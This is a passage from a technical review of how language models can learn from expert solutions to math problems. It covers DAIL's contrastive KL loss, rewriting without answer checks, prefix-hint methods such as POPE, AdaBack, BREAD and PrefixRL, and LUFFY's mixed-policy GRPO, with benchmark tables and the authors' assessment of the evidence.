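They also stopped the Qwen3 traces after 256 tokens, because complete traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens. These models therefore learned from only the first couple of hundred words of each rewritten proof, which is enough to set out a method but rarely enough to finish the proof.

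### Discouraging jumps to known results

The expanded traces still contain rationalization shortcuts. The informed copy, which sees the solution, may alter a calculation so that it gives a value from the solution, or state the value without deriving it. Ordinary SFT would teach the student to do the same on new problems, where it doesn't have the solution.

DAIL's loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P over the next token is from another, Q:

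D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

It is 0 when the two are identical. At each position in a trace, the loss is

D(student ‖ informed copy) − γ D(student ‖ negative reference)

and training minimises the sum over all positions. The first term pulls the student towards the informed copy. The second pushes it away from the negative reference, which is another frozen copy of the model. A simple search program strips the human solution down to its final answer and a list of intermediate results, and the negative reference gets only those. For the AIME problems the list contains just numbers. For proofs it also includes short expressions such as 2k or n + 1, and there may be no final answer.

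For the person's solution to the prime-number problem, the negative reference would be given the answer, 3, and the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 11, which may come up along the way. Without the argument about remainders, it tends to jump from one number to the next. Giving it the full solution would make it nearly the same as the informed copy, and the second term would only weaken the first. If it were given nothing, it would be the untrained model, and the loss would push the student away from its own way of reasoning.

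The push is gentle. Mendes and colleagues set γ to 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 1. If the informed copy gives a token probability T and the negative reference gives it N, the loss at that position is smallest when the student's probability is proportional to

(T / N^γ)^(1/(1 − γ))

Suppose the next token can either start a justification or jump to a result, and the informed copy gives each a probability of 50%. If the negative reference jumps to the result 90% of the time, the student should justify the step about 56% of the time. A trace contains hundreds of such choices, so these small shifts add up.

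### Gains over 128 attempts

Mendes and colleagues built two training sets. For the first, they took 903 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions came from a mathematics community's wiki, often several per problem, and the informed copy was given all of them at once. The second set has 669 Olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US International Mathematical Olympiad team. No program can check these proofs against a known answer, so ordinary RLVR can't use them.

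The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent. BeyondAIME has 100 problems at the level of the hardest AIME questions, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 Olympiad-level problems.

| Training | AIME 2024–25, pass@1 | AIME 2024–25, pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 | BeyondAIME, pass@128 | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@1 | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 51.7 | 4.1 | 41.0 | 6.8 | 33.5 |
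| GRPO on the 417 problems | 9.0 | 53.3 | 4.2 | 40.0 | 7.7 | 32.8 |
| GRPO on over 40,000 problems | 12.0 | 41.7 | 4.9 | 27.0 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| DAIL on the 417 problems | 8.8 | 63.3 | 4.3 | 46.0 | 6.4 | 37.8 |

DAIL's gains are in pass@128. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 38 of the 60 AIME problems at least once, up from 31. At pass@1, it did slightly worse on two of the three tests and slightly better on the other. GRPO on the large dataset raised pass@1 but lowered pass@128. Adding the hint method NuRL to GRPO on the 417 problems lowered pass@128 on all three tests. DAIL is therefore most useful to someone who can check many attempts or plans further reinforcement learning, and offers little to someone who needs a good answer from a single attempt.

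The pass@128 results need cautious interpretation. Mendes and colleagues chose γ by this measure, so they tuned the method for it. Varied guesses can also raise the score. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 128 different random guesses would include the right one 12.8% of the time. BeyondAIME answers have no such limit, so the five extra problems there are more convincing.

STaR rationalization and direct SFT on the human solutions both made the model worse. Models trained with ordinary NLL, on either the human solutions or the expanded traces, scored higher than DAIL on the training problems but lower on the tests, which suggests that they had learned the shortcuts.

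The push away from the negative reference explains only part of DAIL's advantage. On BeyondAIME, the untrained model solved 41 problems in 128 attempts. Training it only to match the informed copy raised this to 44, and the full loss raised it to 46. That last two-problem difference is weak evidence by itself. Mendes and colleagues report more consistent gains for the full loss over ordinary NLL across their tests, but that comparison also changes the target from single tokens to the informed copy's whole distribution.

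Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the Olympiad proofs and tested them with limits of 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With half as many tokens, the trained models reached roughly the same pass@128 as the untrained ones. The researchers attribute this to expert solutions being direct. The result is also consistent with the short training traces, since a model that settles on a method early gains most when it has to stop early. These limits are far below what such models normally use, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would perform with unlimited reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, pass@1 changed by less than one point at every limit, so learning from the proofs did no obvious harm elsewhere.

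DAIL uses human solutions and doesn't need a stronger model, but its results were fairly close to those from training on a stronger model's traces. Mendes and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen3 model on equally short traces from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters. At the 512-token limit, the model trained on these traces reached a pass@128 of 15%, compared with 18% for DAIL. At 4,096 tokens, it reached 55%, compared with 49% for DAIL.

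The method needs a student model that can use the solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained nothing from the AIME set. Its pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24%, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. A Llama model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces improved from 45% to 57% at the longest limit, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen models.

DAIL also isn't a substitute for reinforcement learning on problems that the model can sometimes solve. On small maze puzzles, where a program supplied the solution steps, Qwen2.5-7B reached 20.6% at pass@1 with DAIL and 43.5% with GRPO. At pass@128, it reached 100% with DAIL and 48% with GRPO.

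### When nothing checks the rewrite

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, tried rewriting inside reinforcement learning and abandoned it. They prompted the model being trained to restate each expert solution without changing its meaning, then trained it on the restatements alongside its own rollouts. The restatements were more familiar to the model than the originals, but its accuracy on held-out problems declined throughout training.

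Liu and colleagues blame semantic drift. The restatements often departed from the expert's meaning, especially in solutions with many steps, but they automatically received the original's reward. A restatement with a wrong final answer therefore counted as a full success, and training made it more likely. An answer check would have given it a reward of 0. The policy kept writing the restatements as training changed it, so its mistakes could also affect later ones.

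The missing check seems more likely to be the problem than rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues also used rewritten solutions in reinforcement learning, but their reward depended on whether an attempt contained the right answer, and their model improved. However, the two groups used different data, which limits the comparison. Liu and colleagues drew on several datasets, with solutions written by people for GSM8K, by DeepSeek-R1 for a table-reading dataset called HiTab, and by both people and models for PRM12K. Their models ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They don't say which model or dataset they used in the rewriting experiment, and they give no scores for it. A very small model may be unable to restate a long solution correctly.

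### What a rewrite can lose

Comparing final answers takes little compute and catches the crudest failures, but it misses rewrites that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which models typically produce when they already have the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore add a judge model. Depending on the model, only 53% to 70% of the prompted rewrites passed both checks, as did 60% to 77% of those from the trained rewriter. Wang and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with those of human graders, and it probably passed some bad rewrites and failed some good ones.

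Checks also affect which solutions get rewritten. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both keep the original text when a rewrite fails, so that the problem stays in the training set. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the originals that remained had the lowest average log-probability. The hardest solutions, where the expert's knowledge is most valuable, are therefore the most likely to stay in their original form, which is the hardest for the model to learn from.

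A rewrite can also be correct but lose the idea that made the original valuable. A coach might solve a geometry problem by drawing one extra line, while the model, told to work in its own way, might reach the same number through two pages of coordinates. An answer check would pass this rewrite, and so would a judge unless it compared the methods as well as the conclusions. DAIL's informed copy reduces the risk by pulling each trace towards the solution token by token, but doesn't eliminate it.

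Proofs have no final answer to compare, so the easiest check is unavailable. Mendes and colleagues rely on the informed copy and the loss to keep the rewritten Olympiad proofs sound. Most proofs are also longer than a 256-token trace, so even a good judge could assess only the approach.

### Borrowed answers, familiar reasoning

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) provides evidence on familiar style, though from code rather than human solutions. Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on two versions of 5,000 examples of coding work by Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The first version kept Fable 5's own reasoning. The second kept Fable 5's answers but replaced the reasoning with text from a Qwen model. That model had been trained to reconstruct the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger Qwen model, from Qwen3.8-Max's answers. Replacing the reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B-Base's score on two Python tests, from 64.6% to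 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+.

The first gain is hard to trust, because each result comes from a single run and the score with Fable 5's reasoning dropped to 33.5% partway through training before recovering. The second gain appeared at all five points where Wang measured it. The method is rationalization again, since the Qwen model works backwards from a finished answer, but here the answer is a full response from a coding session, which reveals far more than a three-digit number. A familiar style wasn't sufficient, since the student reached only 47.0% and 24.6% when Qwen3.8-Max supplied both the reasoning and the answers.

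## Can part of a human solution guide the model's own attempts?

A prefix hint gives the model the opening of a human solution to complete, which can let it learn from problems it almost never solves on its own. The model only has to read the expert's words, not learn to produce them, so their unfamiliar style does less harm than in SFT. The main risk is that the model learns to solve these problems only when it has a hint.

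### Why a few lines of help restore learning

Under GRPO, a problem changes the model only if some rollouts in its group succeed and others fail. If each of n rollouts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one about 0.8% of the time, so the model learns from the problem in roughly one group out of 125. If a hint lifts the success rate to 10%, the chance of a correct rollout rises to 57%. But if the hint reveals so much that the success rate reaches 95%, all eight rollouts succeed about two times in three, and the model learns nothing from those groups either.

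A hint can raise the success rate this much because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) consider a solution of n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p, so the whole solution succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps and p = 0.5, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. If a hint supplies the first seven steps, one in eight does. The model can also learn the solution backwards, practising the last step until it is reliable, then the last two, and so on. Each of the ten stages then takes about two attempts to produce a first success, for a total of about 20 attempts instead of 1,024.

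Hints can work even when the expert's steps are too large for the model to copy. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a student that has to get from position 0 to position K on a line. The student moves one position at a time, at first left or right at random, while the expert leaps over several positions at once. These leaps are much like the skipped steps in a human solution. SFT on them is useless to a student that can't make them. A random walk needs on the order of K² moves to get K positions away, or about 10,000 if K is 100. But if the expert landed on every tenth position, the student can start from the last landing point before the goal, learn to finish from there, then start from the one before it. Each stretch takes about 100 moves, so all ten take about 1,000.

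In real solutions, some steps help much more than others. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, gave a model longer and longer prefixes on five hard problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, then jumped. In the prime-number problem, the key idea is to look at remainders modulo 3, which appears in the first line of the person's solution. But if a solution reaches its key idea late, a short prefix may contain only notation.

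### POPE: the expert starts, the model finishes

Qu and colleagues developed Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) for problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed 128 times in a row. The model might still be able to solve some of these problems, since it would fail 128 times in a row about half the time on a problem that it solves, on average, once in 200 attempts.

The hint is the shortest opening of the human solution from which the model, before this training, reaches at least one correct answer. Only openings that end at a few evenly spaced points are tried. If none works, the hint is a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The hint stays the same throughout training.

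The prompt contains the problem, the hint and an instruction to study the partial solution, work out which steps it contains and continue from where it stops. Because the model can follow instructions, it can build on text that it would almost never write itself.

Half of the training prompts for the hard problems include the hint. GRPO draws eight rollouts for each prompt and rewards correct final answers as usual. It treats the hint as part of the starting state and updates the model only on the tokens the model wrote, so the model isn't trained to imitate the hint.

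The hints come from the same mix of human and Gemini solutions that Qu and colleagues used for SFT. The printed example, from the Omni-MATH collection, is labelled human, but it has headings such as "Understanding the Problem", so a model may have edited it.

The table compares the results of training with and without hints, in percent. The model received no hints in any of the tests. The easy problems are those the untrained model could already solve fairly often.

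| Training problems | Hints | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | No | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| 256 hard | Yes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 82.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 83.9 | 38.1 | 67.2 |
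| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | No | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 83.8 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

When the model trained on hard problems alone, hints added 2 points at pass@1 and almost 10 at pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. Hints mattered far more when the training mix also included easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2% without hints, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% with them.

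The hard set is also the training set, so results on the two competitions are better evidence of general skill. On AIME, most of the improvement came from the easy problems. Once the mixture contained 1,000 of them, hints made almost no difference. On HMMT, which is usually harder, hints still added 3 points at pass@1 and 10 at pass@16.

Besides giving the model a problem it can solve, a hint can help it learn the original problem. Qu and colleagues trained the model on just two prompts, a hard problem and an easier companion. When the companion was an unrelated easy problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. When the companion was the hard problem with its hint, the model learned faster. The two companions were about equally difficult for the untrained model, so the difference came from their content.

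### Why the skill survives without the hint

It isn't obvious that POPE should help on the original problem, without the hint. The model learns to continue from a point it couldn't reach alone, but training doesn't teach it to write the hint that got it there.

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to backtracking. Given a partial solution, a reasoning model usually restates the problem, checks the steps it was given and sometimes starts again, rather than continuing directly. A hinted rollout therefore also reaches states that the model could have reached without the hint, and training teaches the model to finish from them. When an unhinted rollout later reaches a similar state, it can succeed, and the reward then reinforces the steps that led there.

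In the prime-number problem, a model with the hint might write, "The partial solution uses remainders mod 3. Let me check: if p leaves 1 or 2, p² leaves 1." The second sentence is the model's own version of the expert's idea, and GRPO reinforces it if the rollout succeeds. Without the hint, the model may try a few primes, notice that 6, 27 and 51 are all multiples of 3, and be close enough to the hinted reasoning to continue in the same way.

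To test this, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction, telling the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. This should leave hinted and unhinted rollouts with fewer places in common. Compared with training under the original instruction, the model solved more problems with the hint but had a lower pass@32 without it. Weaker learning can't explain the lower pass@32, since learning with the hint had improved. The backtracking account predicts this result, though the new instruction might also have changed other habits, such as how often the model checks its work.

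They also compared how the two models approached one inequality without the hint. The hint had suggested a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by the same small number. The model trained under the original instruction considered later terms much smaller than earlier ones, which is a similar idea. The other model set all the terms equal and made little progress. Neither model used a geometric sequence, so the transfer was only partial, even though this example was chosen to illustrate it.

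Setlur and colleagues found stronger evidence that transfer happens, and some reason to think that backtracking isn't the whole explanation. Their method, PrefixRL, takes its prefixes from correct traces that a model generated earlier. In one experiment, they trained only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy rose first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When they used only very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to spread, but there was a measurable gain after 800 training steps.

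The model can learn a different strategy from the one in the prefix. On one hard problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its attempts. During training it gradually dropped that theorem and adopted another, named after Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of attempts. It made the same shift when working without a prefix. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, since an update that changes how the model reasons after a prefix also changes how it reasons from the start.

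They then replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. When the two problems shared a strategy, training on one with the other in the prompt raised pass@4 to 63% on the trained problem and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the trained problem reached only 18% on it. Unrelated pairs showed no such benefit. The test involved just three problems, and Setlur is also one of POPE's two lead authors, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent. But the explanations are compatible. Backtracking can make hinted and unhinted attempts more similar, and shared parameters can transfer what the model learns between them where they still differ.

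### Fixed hints and hints that adapt

POPE chooses each hint once, while AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, keeps adjusting the hint's length. For every problem, it stores a lower and an upper limit on the share of the solution to reveal, initially 0 and 1, and draws a share at random between them. If the average reward falls below a threshold, that share becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise, the share becomes the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0.

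Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the first draw reveals 60% of the solution. Six of eight rollouts succeed, so the next draw comes from between 0 and 60%. That draw is 20%, and only one rollout succeeds, so the following draw comes from between 20% and 60%. As the model improves, the hints shrink. AdaBack also sometimes drops the hint, so that the model practises solving problems without one, as it will have to in use.

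Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on an artificial task with 16 input bits. The model writes 16 pairs of bits. It may choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must record whether the number of 1s so far, among the inputs and the free choices, is odd or even. A random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid. Using AdaBack and 1,024 worked examples, Llama-3.2-1B learned the task in under 700 iterations. SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. R3, an older method that cuts each example at every possible point and trains on all the pieces equally, still had not learned the task after more than 16,000 iterations.

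AdaBack improved base models from the Llama 3 family on mathematics, but it did not help instruction-tuned models or models that already knew most of the problem types. This seems to conflict with POPE's gains on an instruction-tuned model. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Qu and colleagues kept only problems that their model repeatedly failed, while Amani and colleagues used standard collections such as GSM8K and MATH, where a tuned model already succeeds often and needs little help to explore. Qu and colleagues also argue that a reasoning model doesn't need the hint length to change, because it already backtracks to points nearer the start of the solution.

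BREAD, the method of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, gives a hint only when the model's own rollouts fail. It divides the expert's trace into ten parts and first shows the model half of them. It lengthens the hint if every new rollout fails and shortens it if every one succeeds. Once some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, it stops adjusting the hint and trains on that group. On NuminaMath, about 37% of the problems needed a hint in the first 300 steps, compared with 19% on the easier MATH.

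The table gives BREAD's accuracy in percent for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. In the middle column of scores, the models first learned from full expert traces through SFT.

| Dataset | Model | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5B | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| MATH | 3B | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| NuminaMath | 1.5B | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| NuminaMath | 3B | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

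On MATH, hints did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO. On NuminaMath, SFT hurt the smaller model, while hints left it about as accurate as GRPO alone. Only the 3-billion-parameter model gained much from hints on the harder data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also trained that model on 400 problems that it had failed in three attempts even after SFT, and tested it on 100 more of the same kind. BREAD clearly improved its accuracy on the new problems, and the other methods barely improved it.

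*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the hint's length from the model's current failure rate. The model first makes several attempts without help. The hint is then a share of the trace equal to the failure rate multiplied by a maximum, plus a little random variation. With a maximum of 20% and six failures in eight attempts, the hint is about 15% of the trace. Raising the maximum above 20% made the results worse.

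That figure may not apply to other methods. In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues cut their prefixes between 40% and 80% of the way through a trace, and their models improved a great deal. ADHint trains the model to imitate parts of the hint, so a longer hint means more imitation. PrefixRL doesn't train the model to imitate the prefix, so a long one does less harm.

### Who writes the hint

A hint can also name the knowledge a problem requires without giving any steps of the solution, as in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, NuRL, gives the model a problem and its final answer and has it explain why the answer is right. The model then condenses the explanation into a general clue. For the prime-number problem, the clue might be "consider the remainders that squares can leave". If every rollout in a group fails, NuRL samples a new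 group with the clue added to the problem for all but one rollout.

Chen and colleagues tested NuRL on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The clues raised the average score on six tests in mathematics, science and other subjects by 0.8 to 1.8 points over GRPO. Clues written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, raised it by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the first quarter of a solution, a full explanation or the answer itself. The more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model did.

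This is weak evidence against prefixes from human solutions. The model wrote its partial solutions by working backwards from an answer, on problems it couldn't solve. The first quarter of such a solution may be wrong or pointless, whereas a clue only has to name the right topic. An expert's opening steps are more likely to help. A model could easily condense human solutions into clues, and comparing these with prefixes of the same solutions would separate the effect of the hint's form from the effect of its quality.

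PrefixRL uses no human solutions either. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems on which a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times, then kept sampling until it solved each one. They cut three prefixes from every correct trace and trained on both these and the original problems. Pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. At equal compute, including the compute used to find the traces, accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was 45 points higher than with the best competing method, and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B.

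These traces were already in a style that the model could produce. Setlur and colleagues prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the traces are correct and that some policy the model could learn would write them. A policy like that can solve the problem from the start and can also finish it from any of the prefixes, so the two goals don't conflict. They also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Part of the bound is proportional to

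√(D(μ ‖ π₀) / T)

where π₀ is the untrained model, μ is the policy that would write the traces, D is the KL divergence and T is the number of updates. If the model found its own traces within R attempts, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of R.

The divergence would normally be far larger for a human solution. A small model may be unable to write the solution at all, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that POPE may break this assumption. In practice, unfamiliar prefixes may do less harm than the bound implies. When Setlur and colleagues trained the Llama model on prefixes written by Qwen3-4B, those prefixes worked about as well as its own. But a human solution differs from either model's traces more than those traces differ from each other.

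The table shows how little of the evidence comes from hints that people certainly wrote.

| Method | Model trained | Who wrote the hints | Does the model train on the hint's tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | People and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| AdaBack | Llama 3 base models | The datasets' authors, who were people for GSM8K and MATH | No |
| BREAD | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B and 3B | The datasets' authors or larger models | No |
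| NuRL | Llama-3.2-3B, OctoThinker-3B, Qwen3-4B | The model itself or o4-mini | No |
| PrefixRL | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | The model itself or another model of similar size | No |
| ADHint | Mainly Qwen models that also read images, 3B to 8B | Qwen3-VL reasoning models of 30B and 235B | Yes, with reduced weight |

### Learning the words of the hint

Most of these methods leave the hint out of the loss, so the model learns only from what it wrote. This keeps training on-policy, but the model can take in the expert's knowledge only by using it in a successful continuation. Qu and colleagues accept that this may not be enough when a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem. It might then have to learn directly from the solution.

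ADHint trains on the hint but limits how much each token counts. It compares the model's entropy at each hint token with the average entropy in the model's own continuation. A token counts fully if the two are equal and not at all if one is more than twice the other. If a hinted rollout has a negative advantage, ADHint ignores the hint's tokens, because the mistake presumably came after the hint. Removing the entropy weighting lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 58.6% to 57.0%.

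The right choice also depends on whether the model must eventually produce the hint itself. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recommend products by writing a four-token code for each item. If the model gets the first token wrong, it can't reach the right item, so they supply that token on hard examples. They use SFT on the supplied tokens and GRPO on the rest. SFT makes sense here because the code has only one correct beginning, whereas a mathematical solution can begin in many ways and the model doesn't need to learn the expert's.

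### When a model comes to need its hints

Training with hints can raise the reward while making the model worse at solving problems without them. Zhang, Tan and colleagues saw this when they put hinted and unhinted rollouts for the same problem into one GRPO group. The average reward kept rising for the hinted rollouts but collapsed for the unhinted ones.

Suppose a group has four hinted and four unhinted rollouts, and three of the hinted ones succeed but only one of the unhinted ones does. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to 2 for the hinted rollouts and −2 for the unhinted ones. If the hint's tokens are in the loss, training on this group mostly teaches the model to write like the hint. External traces also tend to be longer than the model's own, which makes the imbalance worse.

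ADHint corrects this by comparing the success rates of hinted and unhinted rollouts with that of the whole group. It multiplies each success by the group's rate divided by the rate for its own kind of rollout, and each failure by the inverse. In this example, the unhinted success is multiplied by 2 and each unhinted failure by 1/2, for a total of 0.5. Each hinted success is multiplied by 2/3 and the hinted failure by 3/2, which also totals 0.5. If no unhinted rollout succeeds, the unhinted failures are multiplied by zero, so the model learns from that problem only through hinted rollouts.

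The harm from omitting this correction is less clear in the final scores. Zhang, Tan and colleagues report that when they omitted it, the model eventually lost its ability to reason without hints. But in their results table, a version without the correction still averaged 57.7%, less than a point below the full method and slightly above plain GRPO. That score may come from a checkpoint before the collapse, since they used the last usable checkpoint for competing methods that crashed.

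The researchers also compared ADHint with three other hint methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ADHint averaged 58.6% and plain GRPO 56.5%, while the other three did worse than both, with GHPO at 51.8%, HintGRPO at 43.7% and StepHint at 25.6%. GHPO and HintGRPO pushed the training reward above 0.9, a sign that their hints revealed too much. The researchers used their own versions of the competing methods, on traces that averaged 3,100 tokens instead of the few hundred common in earlier work. The comparison shows that hint methods can fail badly on long traces, but it may exaggerate how often they do.

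Mendes and colleagues report that NuRL failed on a smaller scale when they applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their set of 417 hard AIME problems. The table compares NuRL with GRPO alone, in percent.

| Test | GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO then NuRL, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@128 | GRPO then NuRL, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–25 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.2 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
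| IMO-AnswerBench | 7.7 | 8.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |

Mendes and colleagues found that NuRL did worse than GRPO on all three tests at pass@128, where it also fell below the untrained model, but better than GRPO on two of them at pass@1. Their statement that NuRL did consistently worse is therefore true only at pass@128. They think the model came to rely on hints because nearly every problem was hard enough to trigger one. Chen and colleagues had used about 8,300 problems of more varied difficulty, and found that NuRL raised the model's success rate over 1,024 attempts while GRPO left it unchanged.

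Longer training, rather than reliance on hints, could explain much of the result. The NuRL model started from the finished GRPO model and made five more passes over the same 417 problems. Extended reinforcement learning commonly raises pass@1 and lowers pass@128, and the same model showed this pattern after GRPO on 40,000 problems without hints. Ten passes of plain GRPO would be a fairer comparison. Tracking the model's success with and without hints during training, as Zhang, Tan and colleagues did, would directly test whether it relies on them.

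Training with hints doesn't inevitably make a model depend on them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 40% of each expert trace as a hint, and it also became more accurate on problems without hints. PrefixRL's models also improved on problems without hints, even when every training problem had a prefix. POPE gives no hint in half of its prompts on hard problems. It also scores hinted and unhinted rollouts in separate groups, so a hinted success can't make an unhinted attempt look worse. These precautions seem sensible, but Qu and colleagues didn't test how much unhinted practice a model needs by varying the proportion of hinted prompts.

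### Solutions that make poor hints

Zhang, Huang and colleagues note that a small model may fail to reach the answer even when given the whole solution, because it can't follow the argument. They suggest having the expert model write simpler traces, which would bring back the rewriting that hints were meant to avoid.

A prefix also passes on only the part of the solution it contains. Because POPE favors the shortest useful prefix, it may leave out an expert's best idea if that idea comes near the end. The model might then earn the reward by reaching the answer another way, without learning the expert's method.

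Like ordinary RLVR, all these methods need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so they can't use most proofs unless another model can grade the attempts reliably.

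## What happens when expert solutions are added to reinforcement learning as if the model had written them?

An expert solution placed among a model's failed rollouts gives the group a success, so the model can learn from a problem it never solves by itself. This approach looked better than SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning until researchers found software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines. Both the original experiments and the corrected comparison used traces from DeepSeek-R1. When Qu and colleagues tried the approach with human solutions, they couldn't make training stable.

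### One expert among eight rollouts

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, the method that most later work builds on, in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each problem, the model writes seven rollouts and LUFFY adds a DeepSeek-R1 trace as the eighth. GRPO then computes the advantages over all eight as if the model had written them all. Yan and colleagues call this mixed-policy GRPO.

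If all seven rollouts fail and the expert trace is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the trace gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Without the trace, every advantage would be 0. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages 0.875 and −0.125 but keeps their ratio the same.

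The expert trace loses influence as the model improves. If six of the seven rollouts succeed, the trace's advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.125, the same as that of each successful rollout. If all seven succeed, it falls to 0. LUFFY therefore imitates the expert mostly on problems the model can't yet solve.

### Why unlikely tokens count least

GRPO estimates how to change the model so that the text it writes earns more reward. An expert's text distorts this estimate, because it contains some words far more often than the model would use them. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by

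r = π(token) / φ(token)

where π is the model's probability for the token and φ is the expert's, both given the text so far. If the expert starts a line with "Hence" 40% of the time and the model does so 4% of the time, each "Hence" counts for a tenth. Over many samples, the word then has about as much influence as it would have had in the model's own writing. The model's own rollouts also have a ratio, because the model changes slightly between writing them and learning from them, but it usually stays close to 1.

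The expert's probabilities are hard to get. Computing them would require running DeepSeek-R1 over every trace again, and its tokens differ from the student's. For a human solution, the probabilities don't exist, because the text doesn't record how likely the alternatives were. Yan and colleagues set φ to 1 for every token, as though the expert had been certain of each one.

The ratio then equals π, the model's probability for the token. The gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, and SFT follows the gradient of log π. Mixed-policy GRPO therefore gives each expert token its SFT update, multiplied by the model's probability for that token and by the trace's advantage. Apart from the advantage, this is the weighting used in dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Zhao and colleagues found helpful in SFT.

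Unlikely tokens therefore count least. True importance weights can also be small for these tokens, but setting φ to 1 makes them smaller. If the expert gave a token a probability of 2% and the model gave it 1%, the true weight would be 0.5, but with φ set to 1 it is 0.01.

For example, the model would learn very little from the surprising 3 that opens the person's solution to the prime-number problem. The seven failed rollouts keep their full weight, so the update mainly pushes the model away from its own attempts.

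Yan and colleagues saw a related problem in training. Training reinforced the expert tokens to which the model already gave high probability and had little effect on the others, and the model's entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, this way on about 45,000 problems. It averaged 44.4% on six mathematics tests, slightly below the 45.5% from reinforcement learning without expert solutions.

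They also prove that if every weight stays between fixed limits, importance-weighted training converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer help. This guarantee is weak in practice because a model at a stationary point can still perform poorly, and because the bound becomes very loose when the lower limit is close to 0, as it must be for text with very unlikely tokens.

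### Giving rare tokens more weight

LUFFY's correction, called policy shaping, replaces the ratio r with

f(r) = r / (r + γ)

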